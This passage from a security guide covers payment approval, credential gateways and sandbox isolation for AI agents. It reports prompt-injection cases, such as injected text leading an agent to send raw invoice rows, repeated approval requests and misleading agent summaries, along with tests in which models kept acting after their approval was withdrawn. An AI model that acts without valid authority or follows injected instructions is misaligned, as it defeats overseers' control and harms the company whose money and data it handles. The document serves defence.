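if conditions_met and approvers >= approvers_needed:  ALLOW
else if conditions_met:                               ASK
else:                                                 DENY
```

The facts about the supplier, invoice and order come from the ledger, and `paid_today` comes from the payment process's own records. The worker's proposal supplies only the request. `approvers` is the number of different people with a valid approval for this exact payment.

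The last line denies by default. If the ledger does not respond or a field is missing, the conditions are not met and the payment stops. If a developer later adds a refund operation but forgets to write a rule for it, the payment process should reject every refund.

Suppose the company has already paid 38,500 euros today when three requests arrive in turn:

| Request | Conditions | Approvers | Decision |
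|---|---|---|---|
| 1,840 euros for 40 chairs | Met; the day's total becomes 40,340 | 1 of 1 | ALLOW |
| 6,200 euros on an order for 620 | Not met; the amount differs from the order | 2 of 2 | DENY |
| 7,200 euros for a printer | Met; the day's total would be 47,540 | 1 of 2 | ASK |

In the second request, the model misread the amount and two people approved it anyway. Their approval doesn't help, because it can satisfy only the rule about approvers.

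The second approver approves the printer payment at 16:00. By then other payments have brought the day's total to 44,340 euros, and another 7,200 would raise it to 51,540, which is over the daily limit. The payment process must therefore refuse the payment until the next day, even though it has both approvals.

Simultaneous requests cause a different problem. If two payments of 7,200 euros arrive when the total is 40,340, each check calculates a new total of 47,540, but the actual total reaches 54,740. The payment process therefore has to check the total and reserve the amount in a single database transaction. The total must include payments whose outcome is still unknown.

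A buyer could also avoid the second approver by splitting a 9,000-euro purchase into two orders of 4,500 euros. The gateway in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) counters this by adding up a user's recent actions. Once their number or total value passes a limit, the next action needs a new approval, however small it is.

### Cedar or Open Policy Agent

Ordinary code with good tests is enough for a policy this short. A policy engine becomes useful when several services share the same rules, or when people who don't maintain the gateway have to review them. Two common choices are Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, and OPA.

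OPA's language, Rego, can go through lists, add up amounts and return any structured answer. One query could count the approvers and return ASK with a reason. Cedar returns only allow or deny, and its language has no loops. The payment process would have to calculate the day's total, query Cedar to check whether the payment may go ahead and, if not, query it again to check whether the payment may go to an approver.

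These limits let tools prove that a statement about a Cedar policy holds for every possible request. For example, the company could check that version 15 allows no payment that version 14 refused. An unofficial guide, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, warns that newcomers may find Rego complex. It suggests starting with simple rules in a configuration file and moving to Cedar when a team needs this kind of proof.

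The engines also differ when no rule matches. Cedar denies the request. OPA returns no result unless the policy's author has set a default, and the gateway has to treat a missing result as a denial. In either engine, a rule that forbids an action can fail to take effect if a field it refers to is missing, so it is safer to list the conditions a payment must meet, as in the policy above, than the reasons to refuse it.

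### Between approval and payment

Suppose the finance director approves the 1,840 euros in the morning and the payment process reaches the job in the afternoon. In the meantime a bug in the control plane could change the amount, or a clerk could edit the supplier's bank account in the ledger.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for such failures in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In twelve, the product did something the approval didn't cover, such as running a command with arguments that the screen had left out. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something it depended on had changed. One approved script still ran after someone had rewritten it, and one queued action still ran after an administrator had tightened the policy.

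Kodathala and colleagues audited ten frameworks that developers build on and found similar gaps. An approved action could still be changed in four of the eight approval mechanisms where they could test this. Five mechanisms accepted the same approval again after someone restored the job to an earlier state, which is a concern for any control plane that lets operators reset jobs.

Hashing the exact request, adding an expiry and spending the approval once closes most of the gap:

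1. The payment process builds the full request from the proposal and the ledger, including the supplier's bank account number, and stores it.
2. It writes the request in a canonical form, with a fixed order of fields and one way to write each value, so that the same request always produces the same bytes.
3. It computes a SHA-256 hash of those bytes. If anyone changes a digit, the hash no longer matches.
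4. The approver sees the stored request and agrees to it. The policy store creates and signs an approval record.
5. Before paying, the payment process looks up the bank account again, rebuilds the request and compares the hashes. It checks the record's signature and expiry, and applies the current policy once more.
6. In one database transaction, it marks the approval as spent, reserves the amount in the day's total and stores the idempotency key.
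7. It calls the bank.

The approval record, without its signature, could look like this:

```json
{
  "approval_id": "A-58813",
  "request_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "approver": "finance-director",
  "policy_version": 14,
  "approved_at": "2026-10-07T10:04:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-08T10:04:00Z",
  "uses": 1
}
```

The hash must include the bank account number, even though the worker's proposal does not contain it. Otherwise, someone could change the account in the ledger after the director had approved. European payment rules use the same principle for customers. As Kodathala and colleagues explain, the code that authorises a remote payment must depend on the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the code.

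Canonical form is a common source of errors. Kodathala and colleagues found that Microsoft's governance toolkit writes decimal numbers in Python's own format, so three of five sample values would have produced a different hash in a program that follows the usual standard. Such a mismatch blocks a legitimate payment but doesn't let a false one through. The company can avoid it by storing amounts as text, such as "1840.00".

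The payment process should mark the approval as used before it calls the bank, because a crash after the call could otherwise leave the approval usable. *Agenra* (2026) describes a system for authorising agents' actions that likewise treats an approval as used even if the tool fails. A new payment needs a new approval, but retrying the same payment with its stored idempotency key does not.

The record of spent approvals also has to survive a restart. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) reports that its checks rejected all 452 attempts to reuse an approval, but every attempt took place within one running process. A record kept only in memory could pass that test and still be lost in a crash.

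*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) addresses the opposite mistake, in which one click produces two approvals because a component sent its request twice. Its ledger accepts only one record for each combination of action and confirmation, and returns the existing record when a request is repeated.

Withdrawing an approval is harder, because the approval is in the policy store and the payment record is in another database. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a short-lived permission for one exact action. The paying service uses up the reservation in the same transaction that records the payment. If a reservation lasts 30 seconds, the director's withdrawal may take up to 30 seconds to take effect.

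Relying on the model to check that its approval is still valid is much worse. Santos-Grueiro told five models to act only while their approval was valid, then withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. Without notice of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without authority in 25 of 36 runs. Sending a notice cut this to one run, but the small model Qwen2.5-7B still completed the task without authority in 15, mostly because it had sent the final request before the notice could arrive.

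Kodathala and colleagues also have the approver's phone sign the hash with a passkey, a signing key that stays on the device, so someone who takes over the policy store cannot forge an approval. But the phone does not display what it signs, so the approver still depends on the web page to show it accurately.

### What a human approver needs to see

An attacker may have written the worker's `reason` field, and even a truthful summary can omit a crucial detail. In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent correctly described an email to the user's boss but left out a second recipient. All fifteen language models acting as approvers approved the email from the agent's description but refused it when the gateway listed both recipients.

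Of all the attacks in that test, the models caught 30 percent when they read the agent's description and 98 percent when they read the gateway's. They also refused 16 percent of harmless requests, mostly because the gateway's description showed placeholder text that the researchers used instead of real messages. No people took part, so the results are evidence only about automated approvers.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so only the file's history shows the problem.

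Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's original instruction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

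Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the benefit of arranging that information is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last screen led to 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Only 20 people used each screen.

Half the requests in the study were harmful. In a company where nearly every request is genuine, approvers may get used to agreeing and do worse. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests, so anything a fixed rule can check should stay in the policy.

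For the printer, the payment process should build the screen from its stored request and the ledger. The screen should show the supplier's name, the full bank account number and when someone last changed it, the amount, and the order. The worker's reason should come last, marked as unverified. The screen must also make invisible characters visible, because an attacker can use them to push part of a value out of sight.

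If a delivery may be short, as with the 40 chairs, the approval screen should include the warehouse's record. A rule that compares the record with the invoice is better than relying on the approver to notice a discrepancy.

An attacker who controls the worker can also keep sending requests until someone approves one. Kodathala and colleagues tested seven mechanisms against this, and none limited the number of requests. Their own gateway did, but a simulated approver still eventually agreed 45 to 60 percent of the time. The policy store should cap the number of open requests per job, block a job after several refusals, and treat silence as a refusal. When a payment needs two approvers, neither should be the person who last changed the supplier's bank account.

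### Jing's measurements

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026), a preprint from September, tests many of these mechanisms together on file operations and system commands instead of payments. In its system, a planner drafts actions, a gate decides on them, a privileged executor runs them and an auditor reviews the log. The gate can allow an action, deny it or ask a person. If the person doesn't answer, that counts as a refusal, and a denial stands unless someone explicitly overrides it.

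Jing wrote 313 test cases: 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 dangerous operations in disguise, 31 attacks on the approval itself and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Eight variants of the system add protections in steps. Attack success is the share of disguised operations that the system permitted, counting only the 117 that could have run at all. The main variants gave these results:

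| Variant | Attack success | Ordinary tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full policy layer | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full layer with a check of file bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A variant that accepts only typed actions let through 22.2 percent, but only 18 of the attacks could be written as typed actions, so its result is not comparable with the others. In all the figures, "ask" counts as permission, as if the agent had approved its own request. A careful human approver would stop some of these attacks.

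The byte check makes no difference in the table because it protects against a different attack, a change to a file after approval. The executor hashes the file again just before running it. With this check, the system blocked 90.3 percent of the 31 attacks on approvals, up from 61.3 percent. An earlier version hashed only the description of the action. In a live test, two of seven altered files deleted a decoy under that version, and none did after the fix.

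Another early version accepted some approvals twice and blocked only 77.8 percent of replays. The rate rose to 100 percent once approvals were single-use and the executor itself recorded each use. Jing found four such bugs, all by running the tests rather than reviewing the design. One made two kinds of action always fail, which looked like strict security in the results.

The sandbox produced the largest late improvement, but it also caused all the denials of ordinary tasks. It allowed writing in fewer folders than the gate did, so it blocked some tasks that the gate had approved. Jing first counted 11 denials among the 54 tasks but later attributed five of them to errors in a model of the sandbox, leaving six (11.1 percent).

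That model is the study's main weakness, because the 7.7 percent reflects how Jing expected the sandbox to behave. When Jing ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result, and five of those (7.6 percent) had an effect. The two rates agree largely by chance, since none of the five attacks the model predicted would succeed actually did. One of the real successes deleted a file on another disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented. A direct comparison of results with and without the sandbox is more convincing. Switching it on stopped 45 of 88 attacks that had run without it, and no attack that had failed without it got through.

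Jing also prompted three hosted models to require approval before anything dangerous. Tested on a sample of 150 cases rather than the full set, they permitted between 89.8 and 100 percent of the disguised attacks. However, Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, even though the prompt had told the models to ask, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform if a person answered those requests. When given the same case five times, the models gave the same answer every time in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases, depending on the model.

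One author designed both the system and its tests, though the tests were final before the first evaluation. The author ran everything on a single Windows machine. The percentages may therefore not carry over to other systems. The bugs are more useful to builders than the percentages, because other teams could easily make the same mistakes.

The audit log had one of these bugs. It lost 9.66 percent of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, 21.93 percent with four, and 31.32 percent with eight. A lock that admits one writer at a time and waits for the disk eliminated the loss, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. In the invoice system, losing the record that an approval was used would make it usable again, so the payment process should keep these records in a transactional database rather than a shared text file.

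## Building the execution gateway

The finance director has approved 1,840 euros for 40 chairs, and the policy store has signed the approval record. The payment process now has to turn that approval into one request to the bank. This is the only step of the job that uses the bank payment key.

### One payment from start to finish

The payment process stored the full payment request before the director saw it. The control plane therefore only has to send two numbers, one for the stored request and one for the approval. Someone who has taken over the control plane finds no payee or amount in that message to change. The payment process then does the following:

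1. Authenticate the caller. The control plane connects with its workload identity, and the payment process compares it with a list that has one entry. A message from the model worker goes no further.
2. Verify the approval record. The payment process confirms that approval A-58813 is genuine, current, unused and for this exact payment.
3. Validate the arguments. The amount must be a positive number with two decimals and the currency must be one the company uses. The current policy must still allow the payment.
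4. Resolve the credential reference. The gateway's own configuration, not the proposal, links `pay_invoice` to "bank-payments".
5. Construct the outgoing request. The payment process fills in a fixed template with the account number, the amount, a unique reference and the idempotency key. It copies no header, address or free text from the worker.
6. Fix the destination. The bank's address comes from the configuration: HTTPS, one host, one port and one path.
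7. Attach or use the credential. The payment process first records the approval as spent, then fetches the bank payment key and adds it to the request.
8. Send. The payment process checks the bank's certificate before any data leaves, and waits 30 seconds for a reply. Without one, the outcome is unknown.
9. Filter the response. The payment process keeps the bank's payment number, the status and an error code from a known list, and drops the rest.
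10. Issue a receipt.

The receipt could look like this:

```json
{
  "receipt_id": "T-90127",
  "caller": "control-plane",
  "operation": "pay_invoice",
  "request_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "approval_id": "A-58813",
  "policy_version": 14,
  "credential": "bank-payments, key 7",
  "destination": "api.bank.example/payments",
  "outcome": "accepted",
  "sent_at": "2026-10-07T14:20:31Z"
}
```

The outcome is "accepted" because the bank has not booked the payment yet. The payment process signs the receipt, so someone who controls the control plane cannot forge one. Refused requests should get receipts too, because a run of refusals may be the first sign of an attack. The control plane needs only a short code for a refusal, since a detailed reason could reveal the limits to an attacker.

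Fetching the key only at step 7 keeps it out of error messages and crash reports from earlier steps. Later crashes need separate precautions. For example, Docker excluded its background program from Windows Error Reporting so that crash dumps cannot capture credentials in memory, according to its release notes (Docker, 2026).

Steps 3 and 5 protect the gateway from harmful input. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes a helper function in Amazon's toolkit for agents that put a package name into a shell command. The function checked the name against a list of forbidden characters, but the security company BeyondTrust found names that passed the check and ran as commands in the sandbox. Amazon replaced the list with a stricter rule, BeyondTrust got past that too, and a second fix followed. A gateway should never build a command or a database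 query by joining pieces of text. It should pass each value to the library as a separate parameter, so that no character in the value has a special meaning.

Fetching the next email goes through the same steps except the second, because it needs no approval.

### Three designs

The payment process is a typed service, which offers a few operations and builds the outgoing requests itself. A gateway can also be a network proxy, which adds a credential to any request that matches a rule, or a signer, which keeps a key and returns only signatures.

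| | Network proxy | Typed service | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the caller sends | An ordinary web request without the key | The name of an operation and a few fields | A message to sign |
| What the gateway can check | Host, path, method and headers | Payee, order, amount and approval | Whatever it can parse; nothing if it receives only a hash |
| What it costs to maintain | A rule for each service | Code and tests for each operation, with changes whenever the outside service changes | Little code, but one parser for each kind of message |
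| Which credentials suit it | API keys and tokens for varied, low-risk calls | Credentials that can move money, delete data or grant access | SSH keys, code-signing keys, and payment keys at a bank that accepts signatures |

The proxy is popular because existing tools work with it unchanged. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes one for Docker Sandboxes, a product that runs coding agents in small virtual machines. Like the placeholder system in Managed Agents, it keeps the real key outside the sandbox. It overwrites the authentication header of each matching request. It adds keys only to HTTPS requests, so the keys never cross the network in readable form. But such a proxy has to decrypt traffic to change a header, so it can also read everything else the agent sends to that service.

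A proxy suits a job like the one in ZenML's tutorial *Credential proxy*, where an agent looks up facts in a private wiki. The proxy runs in a separate container with the wiki's token, and the worst the worker can do through the proxy is read the wiki.

A proxy is the wrong choice for the bank. A rule such as "add the bank payment key to every POST request for `/payments`" would let whoever wrote the request choose the payee and the amount. The company could add code to the proxy to parse the payment and compare it with the ledger, but the result would be a typed service with an awkward interface.

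The typed service takes more work to maintain. The invoice company needs only a handful of operations, but a coding agent that works with GitHub may need a new one every week. Someone in a hurry will eventually add a `call_api` operation that accepts any method, path and body, which turns the service back into a proxy, with fewer rules than one designed for that purpose.

Docker Sandboxes also include a signer for SSH keys. According to Docker, the private keys stay on the host, and programs in the sandbox can request signatures but cannot read or copy a key. This prevents key theft, but the signer does not check what it signs, so injected instructions can still get a malicious code change signed. A payment signer should therefore receive the full payment details, compute the hash itself and check the approval record before signing.

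The designs work well together. The invoice company's intake process can use proxy rules for mail and model calls, while the payment process offers typed operations. If the bank accepts signed payments, a small signer behind the payment process can hold the key.

### Anthropic's Agent Proxy

Agent Proxy is the gateway for Claude Tag, Anthropic's product for using Claude in Slack channels, which is in public beta. Each Slack thread gets its own sandbox with no credentials, and all traffic from the sandbox leaves through Agent Proxy. Anthropic lists three possible outcomes for a request:

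- The request matches a credential rule. Agent Proxy attaches the credential and sends it.
- The request matches only the list of allowed hosts. Agent Proxy sends it without a credential.
- The request matches nothing. Agent Proxy blocks it.

The middle outcome lets an agent read public documentation without also giving it an account there.

The credentials are in a separate store, and Agent Proxy fetches one only when a request matches a rule. The setup screens accept a credential but never display it again. An administrator can limit each credential to one host, to paths with a given prefix, or to read-only HTTP methods. The limit on methods is inexact because some services accept searches as POST requests and some badly designed ones change data on a GET.

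A separate store keeps the keys safe if someone steals the proxy's configuration or a backup of its disk, but an attacker who runs code inside the proxy can request keys from the store just as the proxy does. A team that copies this design should have the store log every retrieval and give each proxy only the credentials in its own rules.

Agent Proxy's documented limits cover addresses and methods, so they do not determine whether a person is entitled to what they ask Claude for. By default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can use Claude in channels, even without a Claude account. An employee with no login for the data warehouse could have Claude query it in a channel with that connection. Owners can restrict who uses Claude, and they assign each connection to particular channels. They should therefore treat channel membership as access to everything connected to that channel.

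### Static keys, short-lived tokens and token exchange

A static key works until someone revokes it, while a short-lived token expires on its own, often within an hour. In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, Vinay Thakker, the technology chief of KloudStax, separates how long a credential lasts from whether the agent ever holds it, two decisions that people often merge. He recommends using both short-lived credentials, which limit how long a leaked copy is useful, and a gateway, which keeps the agent from leaking them at all.

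With token exchange, the gateway can get short-lived tokens without storing a long-lived key for the outside service. Suppose the invoice company archives its paid invoices with a cloud provider:

1. The gateway asks the company's identity service for a signed statement of its workload identity, addressed to the cloud provider.
2. It sends the statement to the provider's token service.
3. The provider checks the signature and the address. It also checks that an administrator has linked this workload to a role, which is a named set of permissions.
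4. The provider returns a token with that role's permissions and an expiry time.
5. The gateway uses the token to store the invoice, and repeats the exchange when the token runs out.

The company still has to protect the identity service's signing key and the link in step 3. An attacker with the key can pose as any workload, and one who can edit the link can give the role to their own program.

If a token lasts 15 minutes, a copy stolen at a random moment works for seven and a half minutes on average. The short lifetime helps against a thief who finds the token in a log the next day, but does little against an intruder who is still inside the gateway and can request another.

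Two mistakes can extend the access a short-lived token gives well past its expiry. One is to store it beside a refresh token, which can obtain new access tokens for weeks or months. Thakker calls a refresh token a long-lived secret, and advises tying tokens to the machine that requested them so that a copy won't work on another machine. The other mistake is to give the token permission to create credentials, because an attacker could use it once to create a permanent key. Anthropic's Agent Proxy has an option for Google Cloud connections that refuses requests to create new credentials, even if Google's own permissions allow them.

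Tokens can also carry the identity of the person an agent is working for. Under Thakker's rule, an agent working for one person should be able to do only what both it and that person are permitted to do. An agent that works for the whole business, like the one that pays invoices, should have only its own identity, with permissions for that job.

Many services, possibly including the company's bank, offer only static keys. The gateway then has to hold the key, and the company should ask the bank to accept it only from the gateway's network address.

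### Broad rules and changed destinations

Thakker calls a proxy that adds credentials to any request an agent makes "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". Developers usually set up a proxy this way for convenience. A developer cannot tell which of the ledger's 60 web addresses the agent needs, so they allow them all and never shorten the list. The gateway's receipts make the list easier to shorten, because after a month they show which addresses the agent used.

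Even with a narrow rule, a gateway can send a key to the wrong place if someone else chooses the destination. Some web libraries automatically follow redirects, which are replies that tell the caller to repeat its request at another address. When the host changes, these libraries may remove the standard authentication header but keep a key in a custom header such as `X-Api-Key`. A gateway should therefore turn off automatic redirects and treat any redirect as an error. For the same reason, the payment process gets the bank's address only from its configuration.

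Some protocols depend on a server directing clients to another address. A container image registry, for example, may send them to a separate login server. Docker's proxy lets a user approve that server in advance, then requires the host and path to match exactly, so approval for `/jwt/auth` does not cover `/jwt/auth/`. This will inconvenience users whose server adds a slash, but the error is visible and easy to correct.

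The destination may also have access that the agent lacks. GitLab points out that an agent that takes over a service on its allowlist can use that service's connections. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, an allowed intermediary with wider access was compromised.

### CVE-2026-136998 in Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes lets third parties publish "kits", configurations that set up an agent and list the services and domains it needs. When a kit first requests a credential, the developer approves the domains that may receive it, and the software records those domains.

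A flaw, CVE-2026-136998, made that record less useful than it looked. IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, a Chinese news report, explains that on later runs the software checked only whether the developer had approved the service, not whether the destination was still one of the approved domains. If an update to the kit changed the destination, the proxy could send the real key there without asking the developer again.

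A researcher at Endor Labs found the flaw and demonstrated it with a test key for Anthropic's service. According to PCQuest, it affected 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, in versions from 0.43.0 up to the fix. The published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation.

Docker fixed this in version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. The proxy now enforces the approved destinations whenever a kit uses a credential. There are separate lists for API keys and for OAuth, where a user signs in and the service issues a token. Docker treats an approval that lists no destinations as no approval. If a kit asks for an additional domain, the developer has to approve it. If nobody is there to answer, the sandbox starts without the credential.

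The virtual machine worked as intended throughout, since the agent never needed to read the key. Complete mediation failed because the software had the right record but did not check it on every use, much like the coding tools in Santos-Grueiro's collection whose approvals still applied after a change. A gateway should store the credential and its permitted destinations as one record and check both on every use. It should also treat any outside update that changes where a credential goes as a request for new permission.

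Docker had closed a related gap a few weeks earlier. According to its release notes for version 0.51.0, custom secrets with no destination host no longer work until the user adds a host (Docker, 2026).

### Headers, host names and echoed secrets

stack.watch's *Docker Sandboxes* dates two other flaws in the same product to October 2026. Both came from small inconsistencies inside the proxy. In CVE-2026-105452, the proxy added its own credential but could leave one from the sandbox in a different authentication header, so data could still leak to an attacker's account. A proxy should therefore remove every authentication header it recognizes before adding its own. The payment process avoids the problem because it writes all the headers itself.

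In CVE-2026-105570, one part of the proxy compared host names case-sensitively and another ignored case. A request with capital letters in the host name reached the real sign-in service, but the proxy failed to hide the tokens in the reply. A gateway should convert the host name to one standard form at the start and use that form in every later check.

Replies can contain secrets even when every check works, for example when an error message repeats the request's headers. Docker searches replies for any custom secret that its proxy has just used and masks it in four forms: original, base64, URL-escaped and JSON-escaped. The search does not cover WebSocket messages, and it would miss a secret that a service splits across two fields. The proxy also rejects partial replies. Otherwise, a program could fetch a secret in two halves, neither of which the search would recognize.

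A general proxy needs masking because it has no definition of a useful reply. A typed service has one, so it can return only the fields the caller needs. The payment process returns only the bank's payment number and a status, so a key echoed in the bank's reply never gets past step 9, however the bank encodes it.

### One shared credential in the logs

If three agents use the same GitHub token through one gateway, GitHub's log shows one user, so an investigator can't tell from it which agent deleted a branch. Revoking the token also stops all three agents. Each agent should therefore have its own account with the outside service where the service allows it.

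Where it does not, the gateway's own records have to supply the missing information. Infisical's *Agent Vault*, a credential proxy that is still in preview, logs which agent made each request, for whom, and whether the proxy added a credential, passed the request on without one or blocked it. The company can also put the receipt number in the outgoing request if the service has a field for it. For a payment, the unique reference already does this.

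The gateway must log each use of a credential as well as each connection. In CVE-2026-136998, the log showed that policy had allowed the connection. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the log did not show that the proxy had added a key. Docker's audit records already included the success, delay and error type of each allowed connection, but none of those fields would have helped someone looking for a stolen key.

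### All the credentials in one place

An obvious objection to the design is that it puts every credential in a single target. Thakker agrees and says a proxy concentrates an agent's authority instead of removing it.

The objection is weak for the invoice company because its single process already held all four credentials and also read strangers' PDFs. It is stronger for a company that moves the credentials of many separate agents into one shared gateway.

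Suppose a company runs ten agents that hold three credentials each, and each agent has a 5 percent chance of a break-in per year. The company can expect to lose 10 × 0.05 × 3 = 1.5 credentials a year. If it moves all 30 into a gateway with a 1 percent chance of a break-in, the expected loss falls to 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. But one break-in now exposes all 30 credentials instead of three, and if the gateway were as easy to break into as an agent, the expected loss would still be 1.5 a year.

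These percentages are invented, and a gateway does not automatically achieve the lower one. Stack.watch lists 12 vulnerabilities in Docker Sandboxes for 2026, though most concern files and networks rather than the credential proxy. To reach the lower percentage, the gateway has to be small, simple and separate from the agents.

The company can also reduce the number of credentials that one break-in exposes. With three gateways of ten credentials each, and the same 1 percent chance of a break-in at each gateway, the expected loss stays at 0.3 credentials, but a single break-in exposes only ten. It is sensible to group credentials by the worst thing a thief could do with them. A key that can move money should not share a process with a token for the office calendar, even if the same supplier issued both. Each gateway also needs its own user account, its own workload identity and preferably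 its own machine. If all three gateways fetch their keys from one vault with a shared login, a thief who breaks into one gateway can get the keys for all of them.

Permissions at the provider limit the damage even when the gateway fails completely. In the AgentCore case, BeyondTrust could read temporary credentials in the sandbox, and the role that the customer had attached determined what those credentials could access. BeyondTrust advised attaching no role where the code doesn't need Amazon's services. The invoice company can ask its bank for a key that can create payments but not add users or raise limits, with a daily maximum of 50,000 euros. The company's own policy sets the same maximum, but the bank's still applies if an attacker takes control of the payment process and bypasses the company's.

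Some keys can be kept in a hardware security module, a device that creates a key, signs with it and is built never to release it. Cloud providers rent out a similar service. An attacker who takes over the payment process can have the module sign payments while he controls that process, but he cannot copy the key. Getting those payments signed becomes harder if a separate signer controls the module and checks approvals. Whoever takes over the signer can still pay anyone, but the signer is a much smaller program than the payment process. Hardware cannot protect a bearer token in this way, since the token has to leave the device to be used.

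Every library inside the gateway can read the keys too, so the gateway should use few of them. The payment process needs a web client, a database driver and some cryptography, but not an agent framework or a general library for calling 50 model providers. The company should pin each library to an exact version and hash. Except for urgent security fixes, it should also wait some days before adopting a new release, because others often discover a malicious release in that time.

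Helper programs are dependencies too. Docker Sandboxes can run a password manager's command-line tool to fetch a key, and Docker tells users to keep such tools, and any configuration they load, outside folders that a sandbox can write to. On Linux machines without a keychain, which include many servers, Docker's software falls back to storing keys in a file protected only by permissions. Any program that can read the file has the keys, so a gateway on a server needs a secrets vault, or at least an account that runs nothing else.

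### Rotation and a revocation drill

Rotation means replacing a credential before anyone knows of a theft, which ends a theft nobody has noticed. If the provider allows two active keys, the company can do it without stopping payments:

1. Create the new key at the bank while the old one still works.
2. Store it in the vault as the next version.
3. Wait until receipts show that the gateway is using the new version.
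4. Revoke the old key at the bank.
5. Watch the bank's log for attempts to use the old key. Any attempt now comes from a forgotten copy or a thief.

Step 3 can take longer than people expect, because gateways keep copies of keys. When Docker's proxy fetches a service key from a password manager, it caches the key for 55 minutes by default. If someone changes the key in the password manager at 14:00, the proxy may keep using the old one until 14:55. Users can shorten this time. They can also have the proxy fetch the key for every request, but payments would then stop whenever the password manager is unavailable.

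A stolen key works until the provider rejects it, so deleting the key from the vault does not revoke it. Deletion can also leave an agent with access the operator did not intend. In Docker Sandboxes, a key for one sandbox takes precedence over a global key for the same service. If an operator deletes the sandbox's key, the sandbox uses the global key instead, so the agent may keep its access or even gain more.

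A revocation drill finds such surprises before a theft does. Twice a year, at a quiet hour, the invoice company could pretend that someone has stolen the bank payment key:

1. Start a clock, and stop the payment process from accepting new payments. Let any request already at the bank finish, or mark it as unknown.
2. Revoke the key at the bank, using only the written instructions and the people on duty.
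3. Try the old key from another machine, with a harmless request such as reading the balance. The bank must refuse it.
4. Try a payment through the gateway. It must fail with a clear error, and must not fall back to another key.
5. List every use of the key in the past week from the bank's log, and match each one to a receipt. A use without a receipt would, in a real theft, be the thief's.
6. Install a new key, reconcile the unknown payments and resume.
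7. Stop the clock, and correct whatever caused a delay.

The second step often goes wrong for ordinary reasons. The only person with administrator rights at the bank may be on holiday, or the instructions may describe a web page the bank has since redesigned. A provider may also accept tokens issued from a revoked key until they expire, so the drill should test one such token for every credential that can issue them.

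After a theft, the company also has to check what the thief could write to while they had access. Thakker warns that a hijacked agent may have left instructions in its memory or in a shared configuration file, and that the next session will read them while holding a new, valid key.

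## Isolating and connecting the components

Keeping the bank payment key in a separate process does little to protect it if that process runs under the same user account as the model worker. The Linux kernel documentation's *Yama* page warns that an attacker who takes over one of a user's programs could extract credentials from that user's other programs.

Yama is a kernel module that restricts this. Its setting has four levels:

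- At 0, a process may attach to any other process of the same user, unless the target has opted out.
- At 1, it may attach only to its own descendants, unless the target names another process.
- At 2, only a process with a special administrator's privilege may attach.
- At 3, no process may attach, and nobody can change the setting back without a restart.

Level 1 does not help if the model worker starts the payment process, because the payment process is then the worker's descendant. None of the levels stops a process from reading files that belong to the same user, such as a configuration file containing a password. Each component therefore needs its own account, and only the payment process's account should be able to read the bank key.

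### What the components still share

Separate accounts on one machine still share a kernel, the core of the operating system, which enforces the separation between them. Stronger forms of isolation reduce how much the components share.

| Isolation | What the components share | What could cross the boundary | Start-up time or overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate users | Kernel, file system, network | A kernel bug, or a file with loose permissions | Almost none |
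| Containers | Kernel | A kernel bug, or a container with too many privileges | About 300 ms to start |
| Containers with gVisor | A small part of the host kernel's interface; hardware | A bug in gVisor combined with one in the host kernel; a hardware flaw | About 200 ms to start; slower file reads |
| Firecracker virtual machines | Hypervisor, hardware | A bug in the hypervisor or its virtual devices; a hardware flaw | About 100 to 140 ms to start; under 5 MB of memory |
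| Separate hosts | Network, administrators, deployment tools | A stolen administrator's login, or a bug in a service that one host offers the other | A second machine, and a network trip per request |
| Separate cloud accounts | Cloud provider, the organisation's top administrators | A role in one account that the other may use | As for hosts, plus a second set of permissions |

Processes in a container have their own view of the files and the network, but they call the host's kernel directly. According to gVisor's project description, a single kernel vulnerability can be enough to escape. gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry handles every system call (a program's request to the kernel) with its own code and can make only a limited set of calls to the host. An attacker who finds a bug in the Sentry still has to get past that limit.

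A virtual machine runs a complete guest kernel on virtual hardware. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services built for short jobs, provides only a few simple virtual devices. LWN reported that Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code when it was new, compared with well over a million for QEMU, the program usually used to provide virtual hardware.

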